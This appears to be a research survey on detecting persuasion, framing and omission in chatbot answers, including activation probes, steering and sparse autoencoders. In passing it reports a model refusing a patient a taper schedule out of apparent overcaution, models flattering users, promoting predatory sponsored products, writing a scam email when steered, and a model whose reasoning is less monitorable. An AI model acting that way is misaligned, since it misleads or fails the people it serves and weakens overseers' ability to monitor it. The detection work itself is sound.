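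The prompt for the second step is also a problem because it states that someone has already confirmed the technique. This was true in the experiment, but software in a product would have to pass on the model's own guess. If that guess were wrong, the model would look for a sentence to fit it.

However, none of the six models dates from 2026 or had been fine-tuned for the task. Since o3 and o4-mini were more than twice as good as GPT-4o at naming techniques, current models may well do even better.

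### Which techniques detectors find

Scores differ widely between techniques, which an average doesn't show. Piskorski and colleagues labelled 222 documents, made up of Bulgarian and Polish parliamentary debates and Russian posts from Telegram, a messaging app. Annotators found at least one of 25 techniques in about half of the sentences. The researchers fine-tuned a separate encoder for each language and scored it on every technique. The table gives the F1 for eight techniques.

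| Technique | Bulgarian (XLM-RoBERTa-large) | Polish (polish-roberta-8k) | Russian (ruRoberta-large) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loaded language | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.17 |
| Name-calling or labelling | 0.68 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Appeal to fear or prejudice | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0 |
| Appeal to authority | 0 | 0.61 | 0 |
| Appeal to values | 0 | 0.61 | 0.27 |
| Whataboutism | 0.17 | 0 | 0 |
| False equivalence | 0 | 0 | 0 |
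| Guilt by association | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Loaded language, meaning words with strong emotional associations, is among the easier techniques to label. Guilt by association, which attacks people or ideas by linking them to something the audience dislikes, scored zero in all three languages. Each language had only two to four test sentences, so these zeros mean little by themselves.

A simpler classifier that the researchers trained on the same corpus provides better evidence. It was a support vector machine, an older kind of program, and used only fragments of three to five characters. The researchers gave it passages they knew contained a technique, and it had to identify which one. For loaded language it scored 0.60 in Bulgarian, 0.68 in Polish and 0.32 in Russian. It scored zero for guilt by association in every language, with 85 examples in total.

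Loaded language is often recognisable from the wording alone, but guilt by association may use neutral words, and recognising it depends on knowing how the audience feels about the group in question. A classifier that uses fragments of words has no access to that knowledge, so its failure is unsurprising. The encoders might learn some of it with enough examples.

The number of training examples clearly matters. The Polish encoder, which did well on appeals to values, had 176 training sentences containing one, while the Bulgarian encoder had 41 and the Russian encoder 32. For name-calling, the Bulgarian encoder had by far the most examples and the highest score. But the Polish encoder scored only 0.22 on casting doubt, with 221 examples, and 0.61 on appeals to authority, with 71, probably because speakers can cast doubt in more ways than they can cite an authority.

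The annotators also found some techniques difficult to recognise. To spot a straw man, in which a speaker refutes a distorted version of an opponent's argument, they had to remember what the opponent had argued. For red herrings and whataboutism, they had to notice that the subject had changed without good reason. A detector that reads one sentence at a time is unlikely to recognise any of these techniques.

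Piskorski and colleagues also tested five language models without training examples, though only on the six families. They gave each model a sentence and asked it to list the families present. Micro F1 ranged from 0.25, for GPT-4.1 mini in Russian, to 0.40, for Gemma 3 27B in Bulgarian. When the researchers asked about one family at a time, the models did best on manipulative wording and attacks on reputation. On justification, GPT-4o mini scored only 0.10 in Bulgarian, 0.22 in Polish and 0 in Russian.

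The weakness on justification matters for medical answers because justification in this scheme includes appeals to authority, popularity and fear. It could cover both "Most cardiologists agree" and "Waiting is a gamble".

The scores are also far below the 0.722 that Modzelewski and colleagues reported for the same six families. The age of the models can't be the main reason, because both tests included GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 70B. The tests used different languages and may have calculated F1 differently. The length of the text probably mattered too. A model labelling a whole news article is right to answer Yes if a family appears anywhere in it, even if the model misidentified the passage, whereas a model labelling a single sentence has to be right about that sentence. A tool that highlights words faces the harder version of the task, so the lower scores are probably the better guide to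 its performance.

### Detectors tested on AI conversations

There is much less evidence on chatbot responses. Before auditing everyday conversations, Poungpeth and colleagues had two annotators label 53 AI responses, then used those labels to choose a model as the judge. They compared GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, each with and without worked examples in the prompt and at three randomness settings. Gemini 2.5 Flash performed best, but because the researchers compared 18 combinations on only 53 responses, its lead may be partly due to luck. It also performed best on a separate set of Reddit comments, though at the opposite extreme of the randomness setting.

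*The AI's Poker Face* (2026), a study of spoken conversations with an AI, compares an LLM judge with a human coder on 19 cases. Average agreement across the main categories was 90.1%, but some categories were present in every case, so a judge could match the coder on them by always answering Yes. The presence of evidence was a better test, because the coder found evidence in 14 cases and none in the other five. The judge marked evidence as present in four of those five, yet still agreed with the coder on this category 79% of the time. A flagging tool that made the same error would put unwarranted warnings on responses. The judge also made the opposite error, missing hedging in four cases where the coder had found it.

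Combining several judges can reduce false alarms. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) used language models to label the persuasive strategies in product descriptions, and accepted a label only if all the models agreed. On a sample of 75 descriptions, the models generally agreed less than two human annotators did, particularly about embellishment and fabrication. Requiring a unanimous vote removes many doubtful labels, but it also discards any technique that even one model misses. It may therefore suit a tool for the public better than an audit, which needs to find everything.

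The choice of judging model also matters. In Poungpeth and colleagues' audit, Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled some of its own responses. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) avoids this by using GPT-5.1, which was not one of the models under study, to label appeals to logic, emotion and credibility. However, the replies GPT-5.1 labelled were written by people, not models.

*Can AI-Generated Persuasion Be Detected?* (2026) introduces a benchmark built by prompting models to write persuasively. The audit found that such prompts change the mix of techniques, so a detector that does well on the resulting text may do worse on ordinary answers.

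Some techniques are also hard to label because they only become visible over several turns of a conversation. Markiewicz and colleagues cite a study of manipulative dialogues in which GPT-4o lost track of a speaker's intent from one turn to the next unless the researchers prompted it to reflect. This suggests that models may also miss the kind of escalation that the Boston Consulting Group consultants encountered.

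## Finding framing and omission by comparing responses

A response can steer a reader without containing any phrase that a detector would label. Suppose the chatbot had told the patient with high cholesterol: "Statins cut your risk of a heart attack by a third. You take one tablet a day, and your doctor can prescribe them at your next visit." This version contains no fear appeal and doesn't mention what cardiologists think. But it gives the more impressive of two equivalent numbers, puts the benefit first, and leaves out side effects and the option of changing diet.

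A judge that sees only the response has to guess what a different response would have included. Some tools avoid this guesswork by comparing the response with the source it summarises, the answer to a differently worded question, a neutral rewrite, or a list of what a good answer would contain.

### One benefit, three numbers

With the same invented figures as before, the drug lowers the patient's ten-year risk of a heart attack from 6% to 4%. A doctor could describe the benefit in three ways:

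| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Relative risk reduction | (6% − 4%) / 6% | 33% |
| Absolute risk reduction | 6% − 4% | 2 percentage points |
| Number needed to treat | 1 / 0.02 | 50 people treated for ten years to prevent one heart attack |

If the risk fell from 0.6% to 0.4% instead, the relative reduction would still be 33%, but doctors would have to treat 500 people to prevent one heart attack. According to *A methodological survey of the analysis, reporting and interpretation* of absolute risk, doctors are more inclined to prescribe a drug described as halving the risk of death than one described as cutting it from 2% to 1%, although both descriptions can fit the same drug.

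*The Effect of Alternative Summary Statistics for Communicating Risk Reduction* (Carling, Kristoffersen and colleagues, 2009) reports a randomised trial in which 2,978 people were asked to imagine that a doctor had offered them a statin. The figures were close to those above, with a ten-year risk of 6% and a relative reduction of 30%. Each participant saw the benefit in one of six formats. Of those who saw the relative reduction, 74% decided to take the drug, compared with 51% to 56% in the five groups that saw absolute formats. The gap appeared both among people who cared most about avoiding heart disease and among those who minded more about the cost and the daily pill. Confidence in the decision hardly differed between the groups, so people probably don't notice the effect on themselves. The choice was hypothetical and the participants were unusually well educated, so the gap may be different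 among real patients.

A tool needs only the text of the conversation to flag "cuts your risk by a third". It has to recognise that the number is relative and check that neither the response nor the earlier conversation gives the starting risk. This check would enforce the advice in *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) to report relative figures alongside baselines or absolute changes.

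Supplying the missing number is harder. The tool would need the patient's ten-year risk, which depends on age, blood pressure, smoking and other factors, and the drug's effect on the same outcome over the same period. Without these, it can only suggest a question for the doctor, such as "A third of what?" It also can't conclude that the answer exaggerated the benefit, because the same drug would lower a 30% risk by 10 percentage points.

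### Checking a summary against its source

When a chatbot summarises a document, software can compare the summary with the source to measure changes in tone or emphasis. In *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025) found that summaries changed the sentiment of the source in 26.42% of cases, averaged across the six models they tested, and favoured the early part of the source in 10.12%. Most of the models were small, and one was the older GPT-3.5 Turbo, so the rates may not hold for current chatbots.

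An earlier version of the paper, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (2025), covers four of the six models and reports lower averages of 21.86% and 5.94%. The models summarised 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics and 1,000 news interviews. GPT-4o mini labelled each source and summary as positive, neutral or negative, and the researchers counted a framing change whenever the two labels differed. On the reviews, three models changed the framing in 14.5% to 16.0% of cases and the fourth, Phi-3-mini, in 34.5%. On the interviews, all four changed it in 21.9% to 26.2% of cases.

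The judge's own errors could account for some of this. In the researchers' check of 500 reviews, its ratings matched the reviewers' star ratings 92% of the time. But each comparison needs two labels, and a mistake in either can look like a change. If the mistakes were independent, the judge would report a change in about 15% of pairs even if every summary were faithful, which is roughly the rate it reported for the three better models on reviews. The mistakes probably aren't independent, since an ambiguous review tends to produce an ambiguous summary, so the false alarm rate is likely to be lower.

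In one of the paper's examples, a reviewer praises a tablet's apps, complains about its storage and battery, and ends by returning it. The summary mentions all three. The judge labelled the review neutral and the summary negative, but the neutral label seems to be the mistake, since the reviewer returned the tablet.

The direction of the change also varies. In the Amazon reviews, the most common shift was from positive to neutral, so the models mostly toned down praise. In *Soft Deception by Design*, Quan and Shen found that AI summaries of hotel reviews were instead more positive than the reviews themselves, by an average of 0.23 on their sentiment measure. The increase was greatest for poorly rated hotels and those with few reviews. This may be partly because very positive reviews of a highly rated hotel leave little room for a more positive summary. In *Information Disclosure and AI*,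 a discussion of the study, Holtz gives the sample as 905 TripAdvisor hotels and asks whether a different measure of sentiment would produce the same result.

Alessa and colleagues also tested the effect on readers. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* explains that 70 people read either original product reviews or summaries of them. Those who read summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, against 52% for the originals. The researchers had picked examples with extreme framing changes, so the result indicates how strong the effect can be, not how strong it usually is. The published abstract describes people as "32% more likely" to buy, but the difference is 32 percentage points, which is a relative increase of 62%.

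Sentiment labels would miss the problem in the statin answer, because "by a third" and "from 6% to 4%" are both good news. The measure of emphasis splits the source into thirds and calculates how closely the summary's meaning matches each one, but it ignores the order of points within the summary. Reviews also often open with a verdict, so a good summary should match that opening closely.

The source itself may be slanted. *Historical Review of the Use of Relative Risk Statistics*, a polemical article about cholesterol research, cites a survey of four leading medical journals in which 68% of papers gave only relative risks in their abstracts. A chatbot that copied "by a third" from such an abstract would pass the check.

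### Asking the question with the opposite slant

A tool can also ask the chatbot the same question twice, with opposite slants, and compare the conclusions. For the patient, the questions might be "Do statins work for high cholesterol?" and "Do statins not work for high cholesterol?" The two conclusions should agree if the evidence is the same.

Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *This Treatment Works, Right?*, tried this with 6,614 pairs of medical questions and eight models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models received the same clinical trial abstracts with both versions of a question. Gemini 2.5 Flash then judged whether each answer described the treatment as raising the outcome, lowering it, making no difference or having an uncertain effect. As a baseline, the researchers asked the positive version twice and checked how often the two answers agreed.

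| Questions | Agreement, same question twice | Agreement, opposite slants | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 76.2% | 72.0% | 4.2 |
| Single questions | 75.4% | 72.4% | 3.0 |
| Conversations of four turns | 78.4% | 70.7% | 7.7 |

Answers to opposite questions disagreed 28% of the time, but answers to identical questions disagreed 24% of the time, so about six in seven of the disagreements would probably have happened anyway. A tool that asked each version once and reported any conflict would mostly be reporting random variation. To avoid this, it would have to ask each version several times, which is slower and more expensive. It would also have to compare the answers' conclusions rather than their overall similarity, because similarity scores barely changed.

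The gap was larger in conversations, where the simulated patient kept pressing the same view and finally thanked the chatbot for its supposed recommendation. This suggests that the method partly measures how far a model gives way to the user. *FramingQA* (2026), a benchmark covering law, medicine, finance and robotics, treats framing effects as cases in which a model reasons from a false assumption built into the question, without any social pressure to agree. In either case the slant starts with the user, so a tool shouldn't describe the result as the chatbot's attempt to persuade.

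This method misses a slant that appears in both answers, such as when both say "by a third". *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) uses a version that compares more than conclusions. A judge reads a model's responses on a left-wing topic and a matching right-wing one, compares their framing and language, and gives a bias score from 0 to 2 and the direction of the bias. This can catch a warmer tone towards one side, but someone first has to decide that the two topics are fair counterparts.

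### Showing a neutral rewrite

A rewriting tool produces a plainer version of the response and marks the differences. A rewrite of the statin answer might replace "by a third" with the risks with and without the drug, mention that some people get muscle pain, and suggest changing diet and repeating the test later. The reader could see at once what the original left out. But the original doesn't give the risk without the drug, so the rewriting model must look it up or invent it.

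Models are also poor at undoing a frame. *Recognizing Is Not Reversing* (2026) altered news articles without changing the facts, and recorded every edit to word choice, to how sentences assigned responsibility for an action, and to where information was placed. Models from three families were much better at preserving the facts than at restoring the original presentation, and they could not necessarily reverse a frame they recognised. The test is demanding, because a rewrite could be fair without matching the original article.

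Telling a model from the start to be neutral is also unreliable. When Alessa and colleagues instructed Llama 3 8B to avoid framing bias and preserve the sentiment of the source, the rate of framing changes fell from 21.9% to 21.0% in its interview summaries but rose from 14.5% to 15.2% in its review summaries. For the smaller Llama 3.2 3B, the same instruction raised the rate on reviews from 14.9% to 24.0%.

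No rewriter can produce a perfectly neutral version, because some fact always has to come first. A full list of rare side effects might frighten the patient as much as "Waiting is a gamble" did. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) instead treats neutrality as approval from people on both sides of an issue. That makes sense for politics, but patients deciding about statins don't form two sides whose approval a developer could balance.

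A tool may not need to identify a neutral version, though, because it could instead show that a response is an outlier among several reasonable versions. In Carling and colleagues' trial, none of the five absolute formats is obviously the neutral one, but they led to similar decisions, while the relative format was at least 18 percentage points above them all. "Another way to put this" would be a more accurate label for the rewrite than "neutral version".

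### Listing what the response leaves out

To find omissions, a tool needs a standard for what the answer should include. The simplest design uses a model's general knowledge as that standard. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025) takes this approach with a prompt that gives the model a medical question and an answer, and asks it to list each missing item with a level of harm and a confidence score. The prompt asks for even the smallest omission that could cause very low harm, so it seems likely to produce long lists.

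Models are much better at spotting errors than omissions. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), models reviewed 240 lists of acceptable answers to questions about word meanings. The researchers had added two wrong entries to some copies and deleted two correct ones from others. Qwen2.5-7B caught 70.6% of the additions but only 10.0% of the deletions. The much larger Qwen2.5-72B caught 86.0% and 37.5%, but it also proposed more than five unnecessary additions per complete list. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), from the company Composo, reports the same weakness with clinical notes. Rewording the prompt and taking votes did not fix it, and more reasoning helped only partly. The study concludes that finding omissions requires something external to check against.

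A tool for patients could extract the options and harms from a treatment guideline or a drug leaflet, look for each one in the response, and list those it couldn't find. For the statin answer, the list might include muscle pain, changes to diet and the option of waiting.

*IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) used checklists of this kind to test six models on 60 medical scenarios, with six to eight critical actions listed for each. Some scenarios came in two versions, one from a patient and one from a doctor. In one of these, a patient who has taken alprazolam (Xanax) for three years has ten days of pills left and can't see a psychiatrist for six weeks. Claude Opus refused all five times to give the patient a schedule for reducing the dose, but gave a psychiatrist one all five times. The model evidently had the information but may have withheld it out of caution, so a tool could defend the flag "leaves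 out how to taper" more easily than a claim that the response was persuasive.

The number of omissions found also depended heavily on the scoring method. A structured evaluation by Claude Opus 4.6 found harmful omissions in 551 responses, but a simpler judge, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 477 of them (86.6%) as having none. Two physicians who used the simpler scoring guide agreed with Gemini about as well as they agreed with each other, so Gringras attributes the difference to the guide rather than to Gemini. The structured evaluation also made mistakes. It tagged 329 responses as having addressed every critical action, although it had marked at least one action as missed in 98 of them. Gringras wrote the scenarios to make safety training conflict with good care, so the rates don't apply to ordinary medical questions.

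*OmitEHR* (2026), a system that finds omissions in AI summaries of hospital stays, did better than a judge built on GPT-5 mini. Two clinicians reviewed each system's ten top-ranked candidates for 25 summaries. At least one clinician confirmed 56.4% of OmitEHR's candidates as meaningful omissions, compared with 33.2% of the judge's. Both clinicians confirmed only 28.4% and 6.8%, respectively. They agreed on just half of the OmitEHR candidates that either had confirmed, so even experts disagree about what a summary should include.

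Shoppers can sometimes see the options a response omitted if they ask for them. In *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), a short request for a comparison table cut the rate of sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 in open-source models and to zero in the OpenAI models tested. But users have to know to ask, and someone who urgently needs money may not stop to compare. When the simulated user was in financial distress, the ten open-source models promoted a predatory sponsored product in 958 of 1,000 trials.

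## Detecting persuasion from a model's activations

The methods described so far all work on text. Some researchers instead look for persuasion in a language model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes or generates text. The model represents each token (a word or word fragment) as a long list of these numbers, which it revises in a series of steps called layers.

Research on persuasion has so far shown only that a model's activations contain enough information to recognise persuasion in text the model reads. The attraction of using activations is that they might also reveal what the words don't, such as whether a chatbot that wrote "Waiting is a gamble" was aiming to get the patient onto the drug.

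### How a linear probe works

A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property of the text from a model's activations. To train one, researchers run the model on labelled examples and save the activations at one layer and one token, often the last. If h is this list of numbers and the labels are three types of appeal, the probe calculates:

probabilities = softmax(Wh + b)

W is a table of weights with one row for each appeal, and b contains a fixed adjustment for each appeal. Multiplying h by W and adding b gives each appeal a score. Softmax then raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum, which turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1.

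Suppose that after "Waiting is a gamble" the activations were just two numbers, 2 and −1, and that b was zero:

| Appeal | Weights | Score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | −0.5, 0.5 | −1.5 | 0.016 |
| Emotion | 1, −0.5 | 2.5 | 0.867 |
| Credibility | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.117 |

During training, the language model stays fixed while a program adjusts W and b to reduce the loss, which is −log(probability of the correct label). If the correct label here is emotion, the loss is 0.14, but if it is credibility, the loss is 2.14 and the program makes a larger correction.

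Real activations are much longer. In Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model from Meta, h has 3,072 numbers. When an activation has more numbers than the probe has training examples, the probe can usually fit even random labels perfectly, so a good score on those examples doesn't show that it detects persuasion. To show that, the probe also has to work on conversations from a different source.

### Following a conversation turn by turn

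Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana (2025), in *How Do LLMs Persuade?*, trained probes on Llama-3.2-3B to predict whether the listener was persuaded, what personality the listener had, and which type of appeal the persuader used. GPT-4o wrote the training conversations, about 100 for each label. The probes used activations from layer 26 because the middle-to-late layers worked best.

The researchers tested the probes on two collections of conversations. In DailyPersuasion, GPT-powered agents play both the persuader and the listener, usually for about 10 turns. In PersuasionForGood, two people talk for about 20 turns, and one tries to get the other to donate to Save the Children. They counted these conversations as persuasive if the listener decided to donate.

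An activation depends only on the text up to that point, so applying the probe after every turn gives a curve of the probability that the listener has been persuaded. In one charity conversation, the curve dropped sharply when the listener said "I just can't see doing that" and explained that they chose their own charities. The persuader then wished them a good day, the listener replied in kind, and the curve rose sharply because the probe misclassified the polite goodbye as persuasion. This is a serious fault in a tool that tracks whole conversations, because people often end them politely even when they disagree.

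Across all the synthetic conversations, the probe did poorly until the last few turns and reached a perfect AUROC of 1 on the second-to-last. In the charity conversations, it did best on turns 8, 10 and 12, and additional turns made it worse. Both peaks fall where listeners typically announce their decision, so the probe seems mostly to recognise that someone has said yes or no rather than find the words that persuaded them. This fits the researchers' word-by-word test, in which deleting "No" or "Not" from a refusal strongly changed the predicted probability. A patient who has just received the statin answer hasn't replied yet, so the conversation would contain little that this probe could use.

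The test data also had a possible flaw. Most of the original conversations ended in success, so the researchers had GPT-4.1 write additional failures. A probe could have separated some of the charity failures from the successes by detecting that a model had written them. This probably doesn't explain the result, because a difference in style should be detectable from the first greeting, and the probe did badly on the early turns.

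### Comparison with prompting

Jaipersaud and colleagues also asked Llama whether the listener had been persuaded. Its best scores were almost the same as the probe's and came at roughly the same turns. The probe had a slight advantage because it was trained on about 200 labelled conversations, while the prompt contained no examples. The researchers compared their probes only with prompted models, so it's hard to tell how much the activations added. An ordinary text classifier trained on the same conversations would be a more informative comparison.

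The probes were much faster than prompting, especially when the researchers wanted a prediction after every turn or token. However, the timings exclude the time needed to compute the activations. This is reasonable when the probe is attached to the chatbot writing the responses, which computes them anyway. A separate model would first have to process the conversation, but one pass would provide the activations for every turn, so a probe should still take less compute than prompting the model again for each prediction.

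### Appeals and personality

The probe for types of appeal is the most relevant for flagging, because it identifies what the persuader is doing. GPT-4 and a human annotator agreed poorly on these labels, so the researchers did not score the probe turn by turn. They averaged its probabilities across conversations at each turn and compared the averages with those of GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model. On most turns, the probe's averages were closer to GPT-4.1 Nano's than a prompted Llama's were.

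The paper's claim that probes can outperform prompting at uncovering strategy is based on the probe's average predictions, which are fairly weak evidence because they can hide errors in individual cases. For example, if one persuader appeals to emotion and another cites the charity's record, a probe that swapped the two labels would be wrong both times, but its average would be exactly right.

The researchers' example conversation for this probe gives mixed evidence of its accuracy. They report that the probe's probability of a credibility appeal peaked at turns 11, 17 and 19, and that each peak matched an explicit appeal. Turn 19 fits, because the persuader mentions clear financial reports and reputable partners. But in turn 17 the persuader only explains that donations are anonymous and can be any amount. The researchers also note that the probability was moderately high before turn 10,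 where they saw no clear credibility appeal. In turn 9, however, the persuader names IKEA and Walt Disney Studios as partners.

The personality results were also mixed, and no method was best for every trait. In one charity conversation, the probe's score for the listener's agreeableness fell sharply when the listener asked for more information, as if the question signaled resistance, but the listener later donated 50 cents. A tool with the same fault might label a patient's sensible questions as hostile.

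In both collections, emotional appeals tended to appear in conversations with listeners the probe rated as extraverted. Jaipersaud and colleagues suggest that extraverts may be more susceptible to such appeals, but caution that extraversion is hard to judge from text. Their charity sample for this analysis included only people who donated, so it can't show who was easier to persuade. Both ratings also came from probes on the same conversations, and a lively exchange might raise both. If the link is real, someone could use it to tailor persuasion to a person's psychological profile, a risk the researchers acknowledge.

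### A model that reads and a model that writes

In all these experiments, Llama processed conversations that GPT models or people had written. The researchers call it a proxy. They expect probes to be most useful on a model that is itself persuading someone, but they used existing conversations for convenience.

The results therefore show that Llama's activations can be used to classify the text, but not that the writer had a persuasive aim or that a writing model represented one. In the charity conversations, for example, the persuaders were human, so any aim to persuade was theirs and not Llama's. A model that reads a fundraising letter will probably represent that the letter is emotional, just as it represents that the letter is in English.

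Even in the model that wrote the response, the activations after the words "Waiting is a gamble" will reflect a fear appeal simply because the text now contains one. The activations just before those words are more informative about what the model is going to do.

Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *Where Steering Signals Come From*, provide evidence that this timing matters. They used steering, which means changing a model's activations while it writes. If v is a list of numbers associated with some behaviour, known as a direction, the researchers add a multiple of it to the activations:

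new h = h + αv

The number α sets the strength of the steering. The behaviours included flattery, refusal and mentioning a given topic such as cats. Steering succeeded 47.6% of the time on average when the researchers built v from activations at the end of the prompt, just before the answer, and 19.8% of the time when they averaged activations over finished answers that already showed the behaviour. These rates are somewhat optimistic, because they come from the best settings for each method, and the three models were fairly small. The researchers mention that earlier work on a few personality traits reached a different conclusion about source texts.

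### Testing for a persuasive aim

To run an experiment on the statin answer, researchers would have to record the activations of the model that writes it, before the persuasive words appear. They could tell the model in some runs to get the patient to take the drug, and in others to help the patient choose. They would then compare runs in which the model wrote the same words, so that a probe couldn't succeed by recognising the wording.

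A probe that passed this test might only be detecting the instruction in the prompt. It would also have to work where no instruction mentions persuasion, for example in a model that was rewarded for sales during training.

The last step is to test for causation. The researchers would subtract the direction found by the probe from the model's activations and check whether the model gave the patient's starting risk and stopped calling delay a gamble. The medical facts should stay the same, and subtracting a random direction of equal size should have much less effect. If so, the direction would at least help produce the persuasive wording, whether or not "aim" is the right word for what it represents.

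*Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) contains parts of such an experiment. Sycophancy is excessive agreement with a user, or flattery. The researchers recorded Llama-3-8B's activations just before it answered and used them to predict whether it would agree with the user, on topics that were not in the training data. The AUROC was 0.81 at layer 8 and 0.72 at layer 24. Steering at layer 8 changed the model's behaviour. Steering at layer 24 had a negligible effect, even though the activations there still predicted agreement moderately well, so a direction that predicts what a model will do is evidently not always a useful way to change it.

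The steering also affected more than sycophancy. The researchers had built the direction by comparing agreement with disagreement, so it captured agreement in general, including agreement with users who are right.

### Steering flattery and agreement separately

In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) separated the two. They used arithmetic problems and simple facts that the model knew, and had the user make a true or false claim, such as 18 − 12 = 5. They also inserted praise into some of the responses. They computed a direction for each behaviour by subtracting the average activations without it from the average activations with it.

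In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the activation directions for agreeing with a true claim and agreeing with a false one were almost the same. By the middle layers, the directions had diverged and could distinguish the two kinds of agreement with an AUROC above 0.97. This may help explain why the steering in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, which worked best in an early layer, affected agreement in general.

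These detection scores are correlational, and the scores for praise come from sentences the researchers wrote into the responses. The steering tests provide causal evidence. The table shows the average change across layers when the researchers steered each behaviour.

| Model | Behaviour steered | Change in that behaviour (percentage points) | Largest change in another behaviour (percentage points) |
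|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | Agreeing with false claims | 16.6 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-30B | Praise | 9.3 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | Agreeing with false claims | 10.4 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | Praise | 3.9 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Agreeing with false claims | 7.1 | 0.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Praise | 38.8 | 7.9 |

Steering towards the direction for agreeing with false claims rarely made the model contradict users who were right, which suggests that the direction doesn't just represent falsehood. The effects were weaker on harder questions about common misconceptions, though the behaviours remained partly separable. The researchers had no realistic test of praise, so the result for flattery is less secure. A tool that relied on a single sycophancy score could miss flattery in a model that has stopped agreeing with mistakes.

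Anthropic's related method, persona vectors, finds directions in a model's activations that correspond to character traits. Vennemeyer and colleagues describe it as an automated way to monitor and adjust sycophancy using the same subtraction of averages, but point out that it treats sycophancy as a single trait.

Another trait in this line of work is "evil", which *Steering at the Source* (2026) defines as actively seeking to harm, manipulate and cause suffering out of malice. A direction built from that definition mixes manipulation with cruelty, so it could easily miss manipulation without malice, such as a companion app that prolongs a goodbye by saying "one more thing".

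Changing a behaviour by steering with a direction doesn't prove that the direction represents that behaviour. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) steered models with directions for general roles, such as a sceptic or a judge. The most effective roles achieved 68% of the reduction in sycophancy that a purpose-built direction achieved in Gemma, and 98% in Qwen. A sceptic direction may just make the model more critical of everything, including what the user says, and presumably isn't a sycophancy direction with the sign reversed.

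Steering also isn't obviously better than prompting. In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026), the better of two prompts and the best of ten versions of the paper's own steering method both scored 0.33 for sycophancy on 50 scenarios, where lower is better. Persona vectors scored 0.43. The paper presents its steering mainly as a test of whether the directions have a causal effect.

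### Features found without labels

Probes and steering directions require researchers to decide in advance what they are looking for. A sparse autoencoder instead learns a large set of features from activations without labels. It has two parts:

features = σ(h × encoder weights + encoder adjustment)

reconstruction of h = features × decoder weights + decoder adjustment

The function σ helps keep most features at or near zero, and training makes the reconstruction resemble the original activations. Each feature tends to be active for a particular kind of content, so researchers can name it by reading the text that activates it. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) treats a sparse autoencoder as a set of linear probes without known labels. The encoder detects features, and the decoder gives each one a direction that researchers can use for steering. *No Matter Who You Are* (2026) applies this technique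 to sycophancy.

A sparse autoencoder could help a flagging tool because it might find a feature for fear appeals or guilt trips that nobody had labelled. But it isn't guaranteed to find every feature, and a name given to a feature based on examples may be wrong.

A feature may respond to persuasion that a model reads, cause the model to write it, or do both. Anthropic found a feature that did both. It was active when Claude read scam emails, and strongly amplifying it made Claude write one, which Claude would normally refuse to do. *SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features* (2025) sorts features by whether they mainly analyse the input or affect the output. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) adds that the effect of steering can vary with the input and sometimes goes against the intended direction.

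Features can predict a model's answers much more strongly than they affect them. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) compared how strongly features predicted a model's answers with how much the answers changed when the features were slightly altered, or "steered". The predictive coefficient was typically 130 to 400 times the size of the steering effect, and the two had opposite signs in 21% to 50% of cases, depending on the setting. The study isn't about persuasion, but it is a good reason not to assume that an active "manipulation" feature caused a manipulative answer.

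Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a tool that turns activations into text. A non-specialist could understand the text more easily than the activations, but it would need the same causal tests before anyone treated it as evidence of a persuasive aim.

### Who can use these tools

Anyone can download an open model such as Llama, Gemma or Qwen and inspect its activations. A hospital that runs one on its own computers could attach a probe to it. People who use ChatGPT or Claude receive only text, so OpenAI and Anthropic would have to run the probes themselves or give outsiders access to the activations.

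A model's written reasoning can state a purpose that its answer leaves out. However, OpenAI's *Safety overview*, published with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, reports that the model is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol and that its reasoning is less likely to include incriminating information.

An independent developer could still run any chatbot's responses through a small open model and probe that model's activations, as Jaipersaud and colleagues did with conversations from other sources. Llama-3.2-3B is small enough to run on a laptop, so the patient's questions wouldn't have to go to another company.

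## Explaining why a passage was flagged

When a tool flags "Waiting is a gamble" in a chatbot's reply as a fear appeal, a patient may want to know which words triggered the flag, how fear appeals affect readers, or why the chatbot wrote one. Each answer needs different evidence, even if the tool combines them in a single rationale.

| Question | Possible answer | Where a tool could find it |
|---|---|---|
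| Which words triggered the flag? | "Gamble", used to describe waiting | Tests that change the words and run the detector again |
| How does the technique work on a reader? | A frightened person may act before asking how large the danger is | Research on persuasion, summarised once for each technique |
| Why did the model write it? | Perhaps because of the operator's instructions, its training or the way the patient asked | The instructions, training records, or experiments on the model's activations |

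Highlighting a span only partly shows what triggered a flag, because the detector may have responded to something else. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (2025) describes rationale extraction, which comes closer to showing the trigger. This method usually trains two neural networks together, one to select words and one to make the decision. If the second network receives only the selected words, highlighting them shows everything it used.

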